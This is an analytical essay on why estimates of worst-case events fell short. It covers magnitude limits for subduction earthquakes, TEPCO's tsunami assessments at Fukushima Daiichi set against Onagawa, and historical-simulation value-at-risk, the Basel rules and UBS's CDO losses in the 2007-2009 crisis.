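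In 2006 Kanamori and colleagues noticed the mismatch off Miyagi, where estimated coupling was about 25% from the earthquake record and nearly 100% from GPS data. They raised the possibility that very large earthquakes would eventually release the difference, but also considered errors in the GPS estimates and slow slip. Those doubts were reasonable, because instruments on land measure the fault near the trench poorly, and seismologists had recently found that silent slip could release as much moment as a large earthquake. Sea-floor measurements had started only in 2005, at a few stations.

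Before 2011, the plate-motion budget could not prove that a magnitude 9 earthquake was coming, but it did show that a maximum of 8 was plausible only if most of the motion was creep, and GPS data suggested otherwise. In Scientific American's *Japan's Giant Shock Rattles Ideas about Earthquake Behavior*, published days after the earthquake, the geophysicist Thomas Heaton explained that strain had been building up faster than earthquakes like those of the recent past could release it.

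Slip in the 2011 earthquake was very uneven, and some estimates put it at 60 m near the trench. At 8.25 cm a year, the plates take about 730 years to move that far, much longer than the four centuries of earthquakes on which the official segments were based. In *The 2011 Magnitude 9.0 Tohoku-Oki Earthquake*, Helmberger, Kanamori and colleagues (2011) compared total slip with the build-up of strain over thousands of years, and warned that another large earthquake might be possible just to the south.

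### Why recorded maxima run low

Kagan and Jackson compared the largest recorded earthquakes in 18 subduction zones with estimates from the moment budget. In a catalogue covering 1977 to mid-1995, the largest earthquake in each zone averaged magnitude 7.7. Extending the catalogue to 2010 raised the average to 8.0, and a separate catalogue for 1900 to 1976 gave 8.2. The moment budget gave an average of about 9.4 for the *corner magnitude*, the size near which earthquakes become much rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts. Kagan and Jackson avoid the term "maximum magnitude" because they see no scientific evidence for a firm upper limit. They expect most of the gap between the recorded maxima and the corner magnitude to disappear once records cover a few hundred years.

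Without the moment budget, a catalogue gives only a lower bound. From 425 earthquakes between Japan and Kamchatka, Kagan and Jackson found with 95% confidence that the corner magnitude was at least about 8.2, but they could not set an upper limit. They argue that this simple test could have shown that the hazard map's figures were too low. However, the zone is 3,000 km long, and its catalogue already contained an 8.4. The warning came mainly from widening the *reference class*, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to estimate a frequency from. A seismologist who believed in the segments would have rejected the wider class.

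Kagan and Jackson widen the reference class further and argue that all major subduction zones share about the same corner magnitude, because the estimates for different zones are statistically indistinguishable. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, so two zones could differ by half a unit of magnitude and their estimates could still be statistically indistinguishable.

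The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed width, rigidity and coupling of the fault. The yearly moment grows with about the cube root of the corner moment, so doubling any of these inputs multiplies the corner moment by about eight and adds about 0.6 to the corner magnitude. In 1997 Kagan used a much narrower fault and got a corner magnitude of 8.5 to 8.7 for subduction zones, while in 2004 Bird and Kagan used different inputs and got 9.6. Kagan and Jackson conclude that a magnitude 9 "should not have been a surprise", but their argument is stronger for an 8.5, which was already well above the official figure.

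The return period of a magnitude 9 earthquake is even less certain. The area off north-eastern Japan had 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more in 34 years. The table extrapolates from that count, using Kagan and Jackson's values for the area. One column applies the Gutenberg–Richter law at all magnitudes, while the other uses a curve that drops off near a corner magnitude of 9.26.

| Magnitude at least | Return period, Gutenberg–Richter law | Return period, curve with a corner |
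|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 40 years | 46 years |
| 8.5 | 120 years | 180 years |
| 9.0 | 370 years | 1,240 years |
| 9.3 | 710 years | 8,300 years |

Kagan and Jackson put the return period of a magnitude 9 at 300 to 400 years, which matches the first column. The return period in the second column is more than three times as long, and moving the corner magnitude by one standard error shifts that to anywhere from about 700 to 4,000 years. The historical record fits the longer periods more easily. On one reading, no such earthquake struck between 869 and 2011, and Kagan and Jackson calculate that a gap that long would have only a 5% chance if the return period were 382 years. But they say that the record may be incomplete, and that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large as the one in 2011. In both columns, though, the area as a whole should expect an earthquake of magnitude 8.0, the hazard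 map's upper figure, about twice a century.

The same approach sets no obvious upper limit on magnitude. Kagan and Jackson extend their curves beyond the data and estimate that a magnitude 10 earthquake might happen somewhere in the world once every 475 to 1,750 years. It would need a rupture about 2,100 km long.

### The search for physical limits

Some trenches may still have a real limit on earthquake size. Brizzi (2018) notes that the Mariana, New Hebrides and Scotia subduction zones produced no earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more in the last century, and treats it as an open question whether they need more time to produce one or lack the right conditions. One such condition may be a thick layer of sea-floor sediment, which might smooth the fault and help a rupture spread. But Goldfinger (2013) points out that the 2011 earthquake does not fit this idea, and regards most earlier estimates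 of maximum size in subduction zones as suspect.

The shape of the fault is another candidate, because past giant earthquakes tended to break flat stretches. In *Geometric controls on megathrust earthquakes*, Plescia and Hayes (2020) measured how curved the fault was where 22 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 to 8.9 had struck. They then searched the world's subduction zones for other areas at least as flat, joined the areas that overlapped, and converted the total area into a magnitude.

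For most zones, this limit was well above the magnitude of the largest recorded earthquake. It was over 9.5 for the zone from Japan to Kamchatka, where the record is 9.1, and 9.2 for the Izu-Bonin zone south of Japan, where the record is 7.5. Plescia and Hayes conclude that most subduction zones could produce earthquakes above magnitude 8 over much of their area. They warn that the largest values are uncertain because the formulas used to estimate magnitude from area are based mostly on smaller earthquakes.

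The method gave a low limit for only a few zones, and at least one of those limits was wrong. It gave 7.2 for Vanuatu, formerly the New Hebrides, although the zone has already had a magnitude 8.0 earthquake. Kagan and Jackson's moment budget gives a corner magnitude of about 9.0 for the same zone. A planner there would have to choose between a geometric limit that has already been exceeded and a budget estimate with 30 times the moment of the largest earthquake recorded in the zone.

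More data on fault shape may not settle the question soon. Recorded earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more have all struck where the fault dips at less than 35 degrees and the part that can produce earthquakes is more than 75 km wide. But so few have been recorded that even a real link between a fault's properties and its largest earthquake would probably fail a statistical test. Some researchers simulate subduction zones instead. Eos' *What Controls Giant Subduction Earthquakes* describes one such study, which claims to have identified the factors behind the largest earthquakes. A simulation can cover far more years than any catalogue, but its largest earthquakes depend on the physics the modellers put in.

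## The tsunami design basis at Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO based the first design tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi on a tide-gauge reading, not on an estimate of the maximum earthquake. In May 1960 the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific, and at Onahama port, 50 km south of the site, the water rose to 3.122 m above the local reference level. TEPCO used that figure in its 1966 to 1972 permits for all six reactors, and it was still the licensed design basis on 11 March 2011.

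The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) lists the later estimates. All heights are measured from the same reference level, about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. Water can climb higher on land than its level at the shore, so the table gives both levels where they are known.

| Year | Level at the shore | Highest level on land | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
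| 1966 | 3.1 m | – | Tide gauge, 1960 Chilean tsunami |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | – | Civil engineers' standard method |
| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | – | Disaster plans of two prefectures |
| 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m | 13.7–15.7 m | Trial calculation: large earthquake at the trench off Fukushima |
| 2008 | 8.7–9.2 m | Main ground stays dry | Trial calculation: repeat of a tsunami in 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | – | Standard method with new sea-floor and tide data |
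| 2011 | About 13 m | 15.5 m | Actual tsunami |

The natural ground at the site was 30–35 m high. TEPCO dug away more than 20 m of it and built Units 1–4 at 10 m and Units 5 and 6 at 13 m. The lower ground made cooling water cheaper to pump, let ships unload heavy parts nearby, and allowed the reactor buildings to rest on firm rock. The seawater pumps, which carried heat from the reactors to the sea, stood at 4 m, less than 1 m above the design tsunami. The ground around Units 1–4 was almost 7 m above it.

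Engineers in other countries also relied on historical records in the 1960s and 1970s, but according to the IAEA they commonly assumed an earthquake larger than any on record and placed it at the point nearest the site. Japanese engineers did neither. TEPCO used the height of the wave that the Chilean earthquake had sent across the Pacific, but did not consider that a similar fault off Japan might produce an earthquake as large. The IAEA argues that the Chilean earthquake and the magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964 were grounds for assuming a magnitude 9 earthquake at the Japan Trench. That standard is harsh for 1966, when geologists were only beginning to accept plate tectonics, but fairer for the revisions after 2000.

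### The 2002 method

In 1993 a tsunami struck the island of Okushiri, off Hokkaido, where the authorities had built a 4.5 m sea wall after a tsunami ten years earlier. In places the water reached 11 m. In response, seven Japanese ministries and agencies published a guide in 1998. According to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami*, these bodies told planners to consider both the largest tsunami in the historical record and the largest that a hypothetical earthquake could cause.

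Nuclear plants in Japan still had no standard method for assessing tsunamis, so the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) set up a subcommittee in 1999 to develop one. The subcommittee published its method as *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Engineers using it began with the past tsunamis that had affected their site most. For each one, they built a *fault model*, a simplified fault with a set position, size, angle and slip, and simulated the resulting wave. If the simulated heights did not match the recorded ones, they adjusted the model or the calculation and tried again.

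Engineers then simulated tsunamis that had not happened. The JSCE divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and assigned each a standard fault model, with a maximum size based on an earthquake that had occurred there. Engineers varied the position, depth, direction and tilt of the fault, ran a simulation for each variation, and chose the one that produced the highest water level at the site. They added the average high tide to that level.

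The chosen tsunami then had to be higher at the site than every historical tsunami, whether its height there was recorded or calculated. As a second check, the highest simulated waves along the neighbouring coast had to exceed all the recorded ones.

TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The highest water level was 5.7 m, almost twice the design basis. It came from a model of an earthquake that struck off Fukushima in 1938. The IAEA gives the earthquake's magnitude as 7.9, which TEPCO rounded up to 8.

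The method therefore included a margin, and the JSCE reported that its design tsunamis were on average twice as high as the historical ones. But the margin came from varying the position and tilt of recorded earthquakes, so the method could not add an earthquake where none was on record. None of the standard models placed a source at the trench directly opposite the plant, because no large earthquake was known there.

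The checks could not reveal this gap, since they only compared the result with past waves. Engineers could also leave out any historical tsunami with no recorded heights near their site. This made it easy to ignore very old tsunamis, since a chronicle might describe the flooding but give no measurements. The method followed the 1998 guide in considering hypothetical earthquakes, but it took their maximum size and location from the historical record.

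The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then Japan's nuclear regulator, agreed that the method was adequate. It did not ask TEPCO for the new calculation or formally review it, and the design basis in the licence stayed at 3.122 m. TEPCO voluntarily raised the seawater pump equipment, although the IAEA could not establish whether it raised whole pumps or only their motors. The 2007 disaster plans gave lower figures and led to no further work at the plant. After the 2009 update to 6.1 m, TEPCO raised the pump equipment again.

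### A tsunami in 869 and an earthquake anywhere along the trench

An official chronicle describes an earthquake on 13 July 869, in the Jogan era, followed by a tsunami that flooded the plain around Sendai and drowned about 1,000 people. Modern research on the written record dates back to 1906 (Sugawara, Imamura and colleagues, 2011). *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) cites a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis that gave the earthquake a magnitude of 8.6 and the tsunami one of its highest intensity ratings.

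Sediments can show how often such tsunamis came, which the chronicle could not. In 2001 geologists reported three layers of sand beneath the Sendai plain, each 2–15 cm thick and separated by dark mud. The sand contained microscopic algae from salt or brackish water, while the mud contained freshwater species. The sand layers became thinner and finer away from the sea, as expected if a wave had carried the sand inland. The uppermost layer lay just below ash from an eruption between about 870 and 934, so the geologists attributed it to the Jogan tsunami. They traced it more than 4 km inland, whereas no tsunami in north-eastern Japan had gone further than 2 km in over a century of scientific observation.

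Radiocarbon dates put one of the two older layers at around the first century BC or AD and the other between about 910 and 670 BC. These dates are the basis for the interval of 800 to 1,100 years between very large tsunamis. The geologists warned that another was likely, because more than 1,100 years had passed since the last.

Three tsunamis give only two intervals, which is very little evidence for estimating a return period. Sawai (2017), in *Paleotsunami research along the Pacific coast of Tohoku region*, reports that researchers have since identified deposits from tsunamis in 1454 and 1611. If the 1454 tsunami was comparable to those of 869 and 2011, the last two intervals between such tsunamis were both under 600 years.

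The early Jogan research also gave little indication of the tsunami height at the power station. The 2001 earthquake model produced waves of only about 2–4 m on the Fukushima coast, below the 5.7 m that TEPCO calculated in 2002. The danger became clearer in May 2008, when Satake, Sawai and colleagues presented *Fault model of the unusual AD 869 earthquake off Miyagi, Japan*. Their analysis, based on tsunami deposits and simulations, indicated that the earthquake's source might extend south from Miyagi to the sea off Fukushima.

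A separate warning, which did not depend on Jogan, came in 2002 from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench. In effect, it treated the whole trench as one reference class, so that a past earthquake off Iwate, to the north, was evidence about what could happen off Fukushima. Under the JSCE's zones, the same earthquake was evidence only about its own area.

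### The 2008 trial calculations

TEPCO tested both possibilities in 2008. The government's evaluation did not include a fault model, so TEPCO took the model for the magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Iwate in 1896 and moved it to the trench opposite the plant. The tsunami from that earthquake had reached up to 38 m above sea level on the Iwate coast, where steep, narrow bays amplify waves.

At Fukushima Daiichi the water reached 9.3 m by the pumps of Units 1–4 and 10.2 m by those of Units 5 and 6. On land it rose to 13.7 m at the northern end of the site and 15.7 m at the southern end, both higher than the ground on which the reactors stood. The source was only about 0.3 units larger than the one assumed in the 5.7 m estimate, but it lay at the trench, and the highest level at the shore was 1.8 times the estimate.

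In the other trial, TEPCO used the new Jogan model, with a magnitude of 8.4, and calculated that the water would reach 8.7–9.2 m at the shore. That was enough to submerge the ground around the pumps but not around the reactors. A planner who accepted the Jogan evidence but rejected the government's evaluation would therefore have had reason to protect the pumps, but not necessarily the generators in the basements.

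The match between the calculated 15.7 m and the actual 15.5 m was partly luck. The calculation used a model of the 1896 earthquake with a fault 200 km long and 50 km wide, about a tenth of the area that broke in 2011. At the pumps of Units 1–4, the calculated height was nearly 4 m too low. According to the IAEA, separate parts of the 2011 rupture produced separate trains of waves, some of which reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another. At Fukushima Daini, 12 km to the south, the waves did not combine in this way, and the water at the shore was about 9 m high. Nobody had foreseen this difference, but TEPCO did not need to predict it to know that a tsunami could flood the reactor buildings.

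In a 2006 trial of a prototype probabilistic method, TEPCO estimated that the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m at the site was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. TEPCO did not regard this as the actual frequency.

### TEPCO's reasons for waiting

TEPCO staff gave the National Research Council three reasons for not acting immediately. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. Neither the JSCE nor government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there. The source of the Jogan tsunami was also still unsettled, and settling it required more surveys of the tsunami's deposits.

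The historical record contained no large earthquake at the trench itself, but it did include the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, which was close to magnitude 8 and was the basis for TEPCO's own tsunami estimate of 5.7 m. The earthquake data behind the plant's design went back only to 1611, which is too short a period to be likely to include a 1,000-year event. The lack of large earthquakes at the trench could also mean that strain was building up there.

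TEPCO had more support for its claim about official opinion. In 2007 the Central Disaster Management Council, part of the Cabinet Office, discussed the 2002 evaluation and decided not to plan for a magnitude 8 earthquake at the trench off Fukushima. The council concluded that it was unclear whether one could assume an earthquake source where no earthquake had occurred. The prefectures also left the source out of their disaster plans.

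However, the body that had raised the possibility was also part of the government, so government agencies disagreed. Those that rejected the source did so mainly because the record contained no such earthquake, so their opinion adds little support to TEPCO's first reason. The JSCE method was also not entirely independent of TEPCO. Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that the senior author of a 2007 paper summarising it was a TEPCO scientist at the time.

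There were real grounds for doubt about the Jogan tsunami. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, based on information from TEPCO, shows that Satake gave the company a draft paper in 2008, and that the final version in April 2009 called for further surveys. Between November 2009 and March 2010, TEPCO looked for tsunami deposits at five places along the coast near its two Fukushima plants. It found tsunami sand at the two northern sites, at elevations up to about 4 m, and none at the three southern ones. TEPCO considered the results inconsistent with the Jogan model and proposed more surveys.

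On a coast of high cliffs, a lack of sand is weak evidence that no tsunami struck, because the wave has no plain to leave it on. A Japanese seismologist on the official investigation committee made this point about the plant's site after the accident. Imaizumi, Miyauchi and colleagues had also found Jogan sand closer to the plant than Sendai, at Namie, a town just north of Fukushima Daiichi (*Holocene Tsunami deposits along the Pacific coast, northeast Japan*).

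More surveys might have changed the estimated location or size of the Jogan source, but they could not have shown whether the trench off Fukushima could produce the earthquake assumed in the other trial. The exact height was too uncertain to treat 15.7 m as a forecast, but both trials gave results well above the 6.1 m that TEPCO continued to use. The uncertainty was therefore a poor reason to keep protecting the plant only to the lowest estimate.

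Waiting also meant a delay of several years. In 2009 TEPCO and other operators asked the JSCE to review its source models. TEPCO staff expected the review to take about three years and lead to a new method in 2013. NISA's own review of earthquake safety, which began in 2006, was not due to cover tsunamis at the plant until 2016. TEPCO formed an internal group to study tsunami protection in August 2010, but the company took no interim measures against the higher figures.

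The National Research Council found this lack of urgency "puzzling", because TEPCO had acted quickly on earthquakes. After an earthquake hit its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, the company gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors. Both proved useful in 2011. One difference is that the 2007 earthquake had happened at a TEPCO plant, whereas the company knew of the large tsunami only from a calculation.

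### Whether earlier action would have prevented the accident

Synolakis and Kânoğlu, both tsunami researchers, argue that the accident was preventable and that TEPCO's hazard studies contained mistakes that almost no experienced tsunami engineer would have made. They object mainly to the choice of design earthquake. They write that the best practice for a nuclear plant is to assume that the largest known event could strike anywhere along the relevant coast, and they find it inconceivable that neighbouring plants had different design earthquakes. The idea that a large earthquake may differ from the previous one at the same trench was also familiar in Japan. Masataka Ando had argued this for the Nankai Trough, in work that other papers had cited 369 times by the end of 2010.

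Synolakis and Kânoğlu also criticise a study that TEPCO presented in November 2010. It gave a maximum water level of 5.7 m, from a 4.4 m tsunami and a 1.3 m tide, and apparently did not calculate how far the water would run up onto the site. A long wave can rise to more than twice its original height against a vertical wall. Synolakis and Kânoğlu describe the study as new and as a last chance to avoid the accident. It may have mostly restated old results, since the total was the same as in 2002 and TEPCO already had the higher figure from 2009. They also say that TEPCO's local source had a magnitude of 7.5, whereas the IAEA gives 8 for the 2002 calculation. With either magnitude, TEPCO did not include a source at the trench off Fukushima.

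The earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and the tsunami then disabled 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators, many of which were in basements. Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that generators only 6 m above the plant's main ground level would probably have survived, and they estimate the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. They reject the objection that TEPCO had too little time, citing a power failure on the Greek island of Thera in 2013, when generators arrived by ferry in less than 24 hours.

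The National Research Council is more cautious. It lists measures that TEPCO could have taken without rebuilding the harbour, such as raising generators, batteries and switchgear, sealing doorways, and keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It warns that these might not have been enough to protect the plant, though they might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time. Synolakis and Kânoğlu call this caution "probably wrong". They compare it to the argument of a driver who follows too closely and then says in court that the brakes might have failed anyway.

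The comparison is better evidence that the company was at fault than that the precaution would have worked. A company can be at fault for omitting a precaution even if nobody can prove that it would have worked. The best evidence on whether this one would have worked comes from Unit 6, where one air-cooled generator survived with its distribution panel and supplied enough power to keep Units 5 and 6 safe. At Units 1–4 the water also damaged distribution panels and batteries, so a generator on the hill would have needed a working connection to the reactors.

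Fuel damage in Unit 1 probably began 4–7 hours after the loss of power, compared with 36–50 hours in Unit 3 and 75–85 hours in Unit 2. Spare equipment that workers could connect within a day might therefore have saved Units 2 and 3 but not Unit 1. Saving all three would probably have required protected generators and panels that were ready to run immediately.

The Tokai Daini plant, further south, suggests what was possible in the time available. After Ibaraki Prefecture published its tsunami scenario in 2007, the plant's operator decided to build a higher wall around the seawater pumps. Workers completed a 6.1 m side wall on 9 March 2011, two days before a wave of about 5.4 m arrived. The water still disabled the pump for one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. Since this small wall took more than three years, TEPCO could hardly have finished a large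 sea wall between the 2008 calculations and the tsunami. Sealing doors and moving generators would have been far more feasible.

### Why Onagawa stayed dry

The Onagawa plant, operated by the Tohoku Electric Power Company, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a wave of about the same height. The main plant grounds did not flood, and all three reactors shut down safely.

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
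|---|---|---|
| Distance from epicentre | 80 km | 150 km |
| Tsunami height in first permit | 2–3 m | 3.1 m |
| Main ground level | 14.8 m | 10 m (Units 1–4) |
| JSCE method, 2002 | 13.6 m | 5.7 m |
| Tsunami in 2011 | About 13 m | About 13 m |

In 1968 a committee of the company's civil engineers interviewed local people and estimated, from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, that the likely maximum at Onagawa was about 3 m, no higher than the first estimate for Fukushima. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. Nobody knew how high those had been at Onagawa, but the company built the plant at a height of 14.8 m, nearly five times the estimated maximum.

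So the longer record gave Onagawa's engineers a reason to distrust their estimate and leave a very wide margin above it, although it did not raise the estimate itself. The ground at Onagawa was about 12 m above the expected tsunami, compared with 7 m at Fukushima Daiichi. If TEPCO had used the same margin as Onagawa, its main ground would have been at about 15 m, just under the highest level the water reached on land in 2011.

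Caution was easier at Onagawa because the plant is on an indented coast with V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, and people in the region remembered very destructive ones. The coast at Fukushima is fairly straight, and its recorded tsunamis were only a few metres high. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also credit Tohoku Electric with a better safety culture. The company kept revising its tsunami estimate, to 9.1 m in 1987 after simulating the 1611 tsunami, and to 13.6 m in 2002.

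That last figure came from the same JSCE method that gave 5.7 m at Fukushima, and it was within about 1 m of the actual wave. The method worked better at Onagawa because the record for the sea to its north already contained large earthquakes and tsunamis. The modelled earthquake was still smaller than the magnitude 9 that occurred, but it happened to produce a wave of about the right height.

The margin was also nearly too small. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about 1 m, to roughly 13.8 m according to the American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*. That left less than 1 m above a 13 m wave, and the IAEA puts the wave at 13.8 m, about the same height as the ground. Seawater entered the basement of one reactor building through a pump conduit and disabled the cooling for two emergency generators. But other generators kept running,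 and one of the plant's five outside power lines had survived the earthquake.

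## Value at risk before and during the 2007–2009 financial crisis

TEPCO had only a few large tsunamis to learn from, whereas banks got new prices for thousands of assets and recalculated their risk every trading day. But the usual value-at-risk method used only the last few years of prices, and it could not produce a loss estimate larger than the worst loss those prices implied.

### Historical simulation

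In *historical simulation*, an analyst works out what the bank's current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days, about a year. Suppose the bank holds $60 million of shares and $40 million of bonds, and on one of those days share prices fell by 3% while bond prices rose by 0.5%. The same moves today would cost the bank $1.8 million on the shares and earn it $0.2 million on the bonds, a net loss of $1.6 million, or 1.6% of the portfolio.

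The analyst does this for all 250 days, ranks the results and finds the loss exceeded on only 1% of days. That is 2.5 days out of 250, so the 99% VaR is roughly the third-worst loss. The table shows a calm year, then the same year with a much worse loss on its worst day.

| | Six worst losses (% of portfolio) | VaR (third-worst loss) | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year | 2.0, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.7% | 1.67% |
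| Same year with one very bad day | 8.0, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.7% | 2.67% |

The VaR stays the same because it depends only on the third-worst loss, while the average of the six losses rises by 60%. Six days are 2.4% of the window, so this average is close to the *expected shortfall* at 97.5%, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. It reflects the 8% loss but is still only a third of that size.

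Neither measure can exceed the worst loss in the window. A cautious bank could raise the confidence level from 99% to 99.9%, but in the calm year its estimate would only be the largest of the 250 losses, 2.0%. A bad day also counts only while it is in the window, so with 250 days of data, the stock market crash of October 1987 would have dropped out about a year later.

Some banks instead fit a bell curve to the data in the window and place the 99% point 2.33 standard deviations from the average. The resulting VaR can exceed the worst loss in the window, but the standard deviation is still calculated from the same days.

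Historical simulation is popular because it is practical. A large bank's portfolio may depend on several thousand prices and rates, and each past day provides a complete set of moves that happened together. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks, three of which used standard historical simulation. The five banks used between one and five years of past data, with an average of about three.

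### The 1996 rules

The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) required banks with their own models to calculate VaR every day, at 99% confidence, for a ten-day price move, using at least one year of data. They could estimate the ten-day figure by multiplying a one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The multiplier of three used to set capital requirements was a minimum, and supervisors could raise it by up to 1 if the model performed badly.

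For the portfolio in the table, a steady one-day VaR of 1.7% gives a ten-day VaR of 5.4% and a capital requirement of 16%. That requirement is twice the 8% one-day loss, so the multiplier could provide a substantial margin even though the VaR had not captured that loss.

Actual requirements were much lower relative to the assets. *The Turner Review* reports that four unnamed banks in 2007 had capital requirements for market risk of between 0.1% and 1.1% of their trading assets. At 0.1%, a bank needed $100 million of capital for $100 billion of assets. VaR lets gains on one position offset losses on another, and the models treated highly rated securities as very safe. When the resulting VaR was close to zero, tripling it added little capital.

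Supervisors also compared each model's estimates with the bank's results, a procedure called *backtesting*. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), a bank counted its *exceptions*, the days in the past year on which it had lost more than its one-day VaR. An accurate 99% model should have two or three exceptions in 250 days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Usual minimum multiplier |
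|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4–3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

If the days are independent, an accurate model has only about a 0.03% chance of reaching the red zone. The test is much worse at detecting a bad model. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so averages five exceptions a year, still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Testing over a calm year also shows only how a model performs in calm markets. The full penalty, which applied only after ten exceptions, raised the capital requirement by just a third.

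The Committee knew that backtesting could not solve this problem. It wrote that markets may change so that earlier estimates no longer fit, a weakness "inherent in the reliance on past market behaviour". The rules let supervisors require a shorter window if volatility jumped. They did not specifically provide for a longer window during a calm period, although supervisors could always set stricter standards.

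Stress tests were supposed to cover events outside the data window. The 1996 rules required them and suggested testing the current portfolio against the 1987 crash, the European currency crises of 1992 and 1993, and the fall in bond markets in early 1994. Banks also had to design scenarios for their own weak points. But the capital formula used only VaR. If a stress test showed a large loss, supervisors expected the bank to reduce or hedge the position, so the tests' effect depended on how severe the bank's chosen scenarios were and whether its managers believed them.

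### The calm decade and the 25-standard-deviation days

Haldane found that British economic growth was four times as variable over the long run as in the calm decade before the crisis, unemployment five times and earnings twelve times. Even 25 years of growth figures understated the risk, since the worst of them was less than half as bad as the long-run average for a 1-in-25-year shock.

Haldane then compared the worst months in the history of British shares with the calm decade. If monthly returns had followed a bell curve with that decade's spread, October 1987 would have been a 6.5-standard-deviation event, expected about once in two billion years, and September 1720, when the South Sea bubble burst, a 12.7-standard-deviation event. October 1987 is much more relevant to the banks of 2007, because many of the bankers could remember it. A risk manager could fairly object that the market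 of 1720 had little in common with that of 2007.

Low estimates of risk also led to low prices. Haldane calculated what a firm would have charged in mid-2007 to insure investors against a fall in British share prices if it had relied on the calm decade's data. The price of insurance that paid out after any fall from the current level would have been about 45% below the price implied by the long-run data. For insurance that paid out only after share prices had halved, the gap would have been nearly 90%. The error was largest for the rarest events because a calm sample contains the least information about them.

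In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane notes that under a bell curve, even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should occur only about once in the age of the universe. A 25-standard-deviation loss should occur about once in a period 6 × 10<sup>124</sup> times that long.

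Viniar may not have meant the number literally, but any figure near it is strong evidence against the model. The standard deviation here is the model's estimate of a typical move, so a 25-standard-deviation loss is 25 times that estimate. If the true standard deviation had been ten times the model's, the same loss would have been 2.5 standard deviations, and a loss at least that large happens about once in 160 trading days. Someone who had given this explanation only a one-in-a-billion chance beforehand should still prefer it after one such day, because the loss would be so much less likely if the model's bell curve were correct.

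A heavier tail can explain a single extreme day, but "several days in a row" is much harder to explain. If each such day has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the days are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion. A run of extreme days suggests that the markets had become more volatile, or that one cause was driving prices on all of them. The model's estimate of volatility was out of date, and changing the shape of the distribution without updating that estimate would not have fixed the problem.

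Haldane blames disaster myopia for how few people worried about this. He points out that the last three system-wide crises, in 1987, 1998 and 2007, were roughly ten years apart, and suggests half-seriously that risk managers' memories may last about a decade. He criticises regulators too, because the stress tests they required also relied too heavily on the calm years.

### UBS and its top-rated mortgage securities

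In 2007 and the first half of 2008, the Swiss bank UBS wrote down $42.8 billion on investments backed mostly by American mortgages, far more than most of its competitors. The national regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, investigated the causes, and its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how a very large risk disappeared from the bank's own reports.

About half of the write-downs came from *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs). A CDO pools debts, in this case mostly securities backed by home loans, and divides them into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche takes none until those below it are wiped out. UBS created CDOs and sold them to investors but kept many of the top tranches, which had the highest rating, AAA, but paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. UBS held about $50 billion of these when the crisis began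 and later wrote off $21.7 billion (43%).

UBS treated these tranches as VaR-neutral, meaning buying more of them did not increase the bank's measured risk. As a result, they did not appear in key internal risk reports. A simple cap on their face value would have limited the damage, but most of the business lines had no such cap.

The bank's hedges hid the risk further. UBS had bought protection on some of the tranches, often covering only the first 2–4% of losses. Its reports to senior managers showed positions after hedging, and counted a tranche with even this little protection as hedged. A 43% loss on $10 billion of tranches would have been $4.3 billion, of which such a hedge would have covered $200–400 million. UBS bought other hedges from specialist insurers, but overlooked that these insurers were more likely to fail if the CDOs lost value.

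Past losses were a very poor guide to the risk of a CDO's top tranches. Suppose that a CDO contains the middle slices of many mortgage pools, and that each slice takes the losses between 5% and 8% of its pool. If mortgage losses stay below 5%, the slices lose nothing. If losses reach 6.5% in every pool, the slices lose half their value, and at 8% they are worthless, along with every tranche of the CDO. If mortgage losses had always been between 1% and 4%, the CDO would have looked perfectly safe, however many years the record covered. The Commission notes that the lower tranches of a CDO can vanish quite suddenly in a falling market, so a CDO's AAA rating did not mean the same as a government bond's.

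The group's top executives managed risk mainly through stress tests, which also failed. UBS had based the tests on historical statistics, and the actual shocks were far larger than any they included. Staff had considered harsher assumptions that might have captured the disruption, but discarded them as unrealistic. TEPCO handled its 15.7 m estimate similarly, although it had completed a calculation for its own site, whereas it is unclear how large a loss the harsher assumptions would have shown at UBS.

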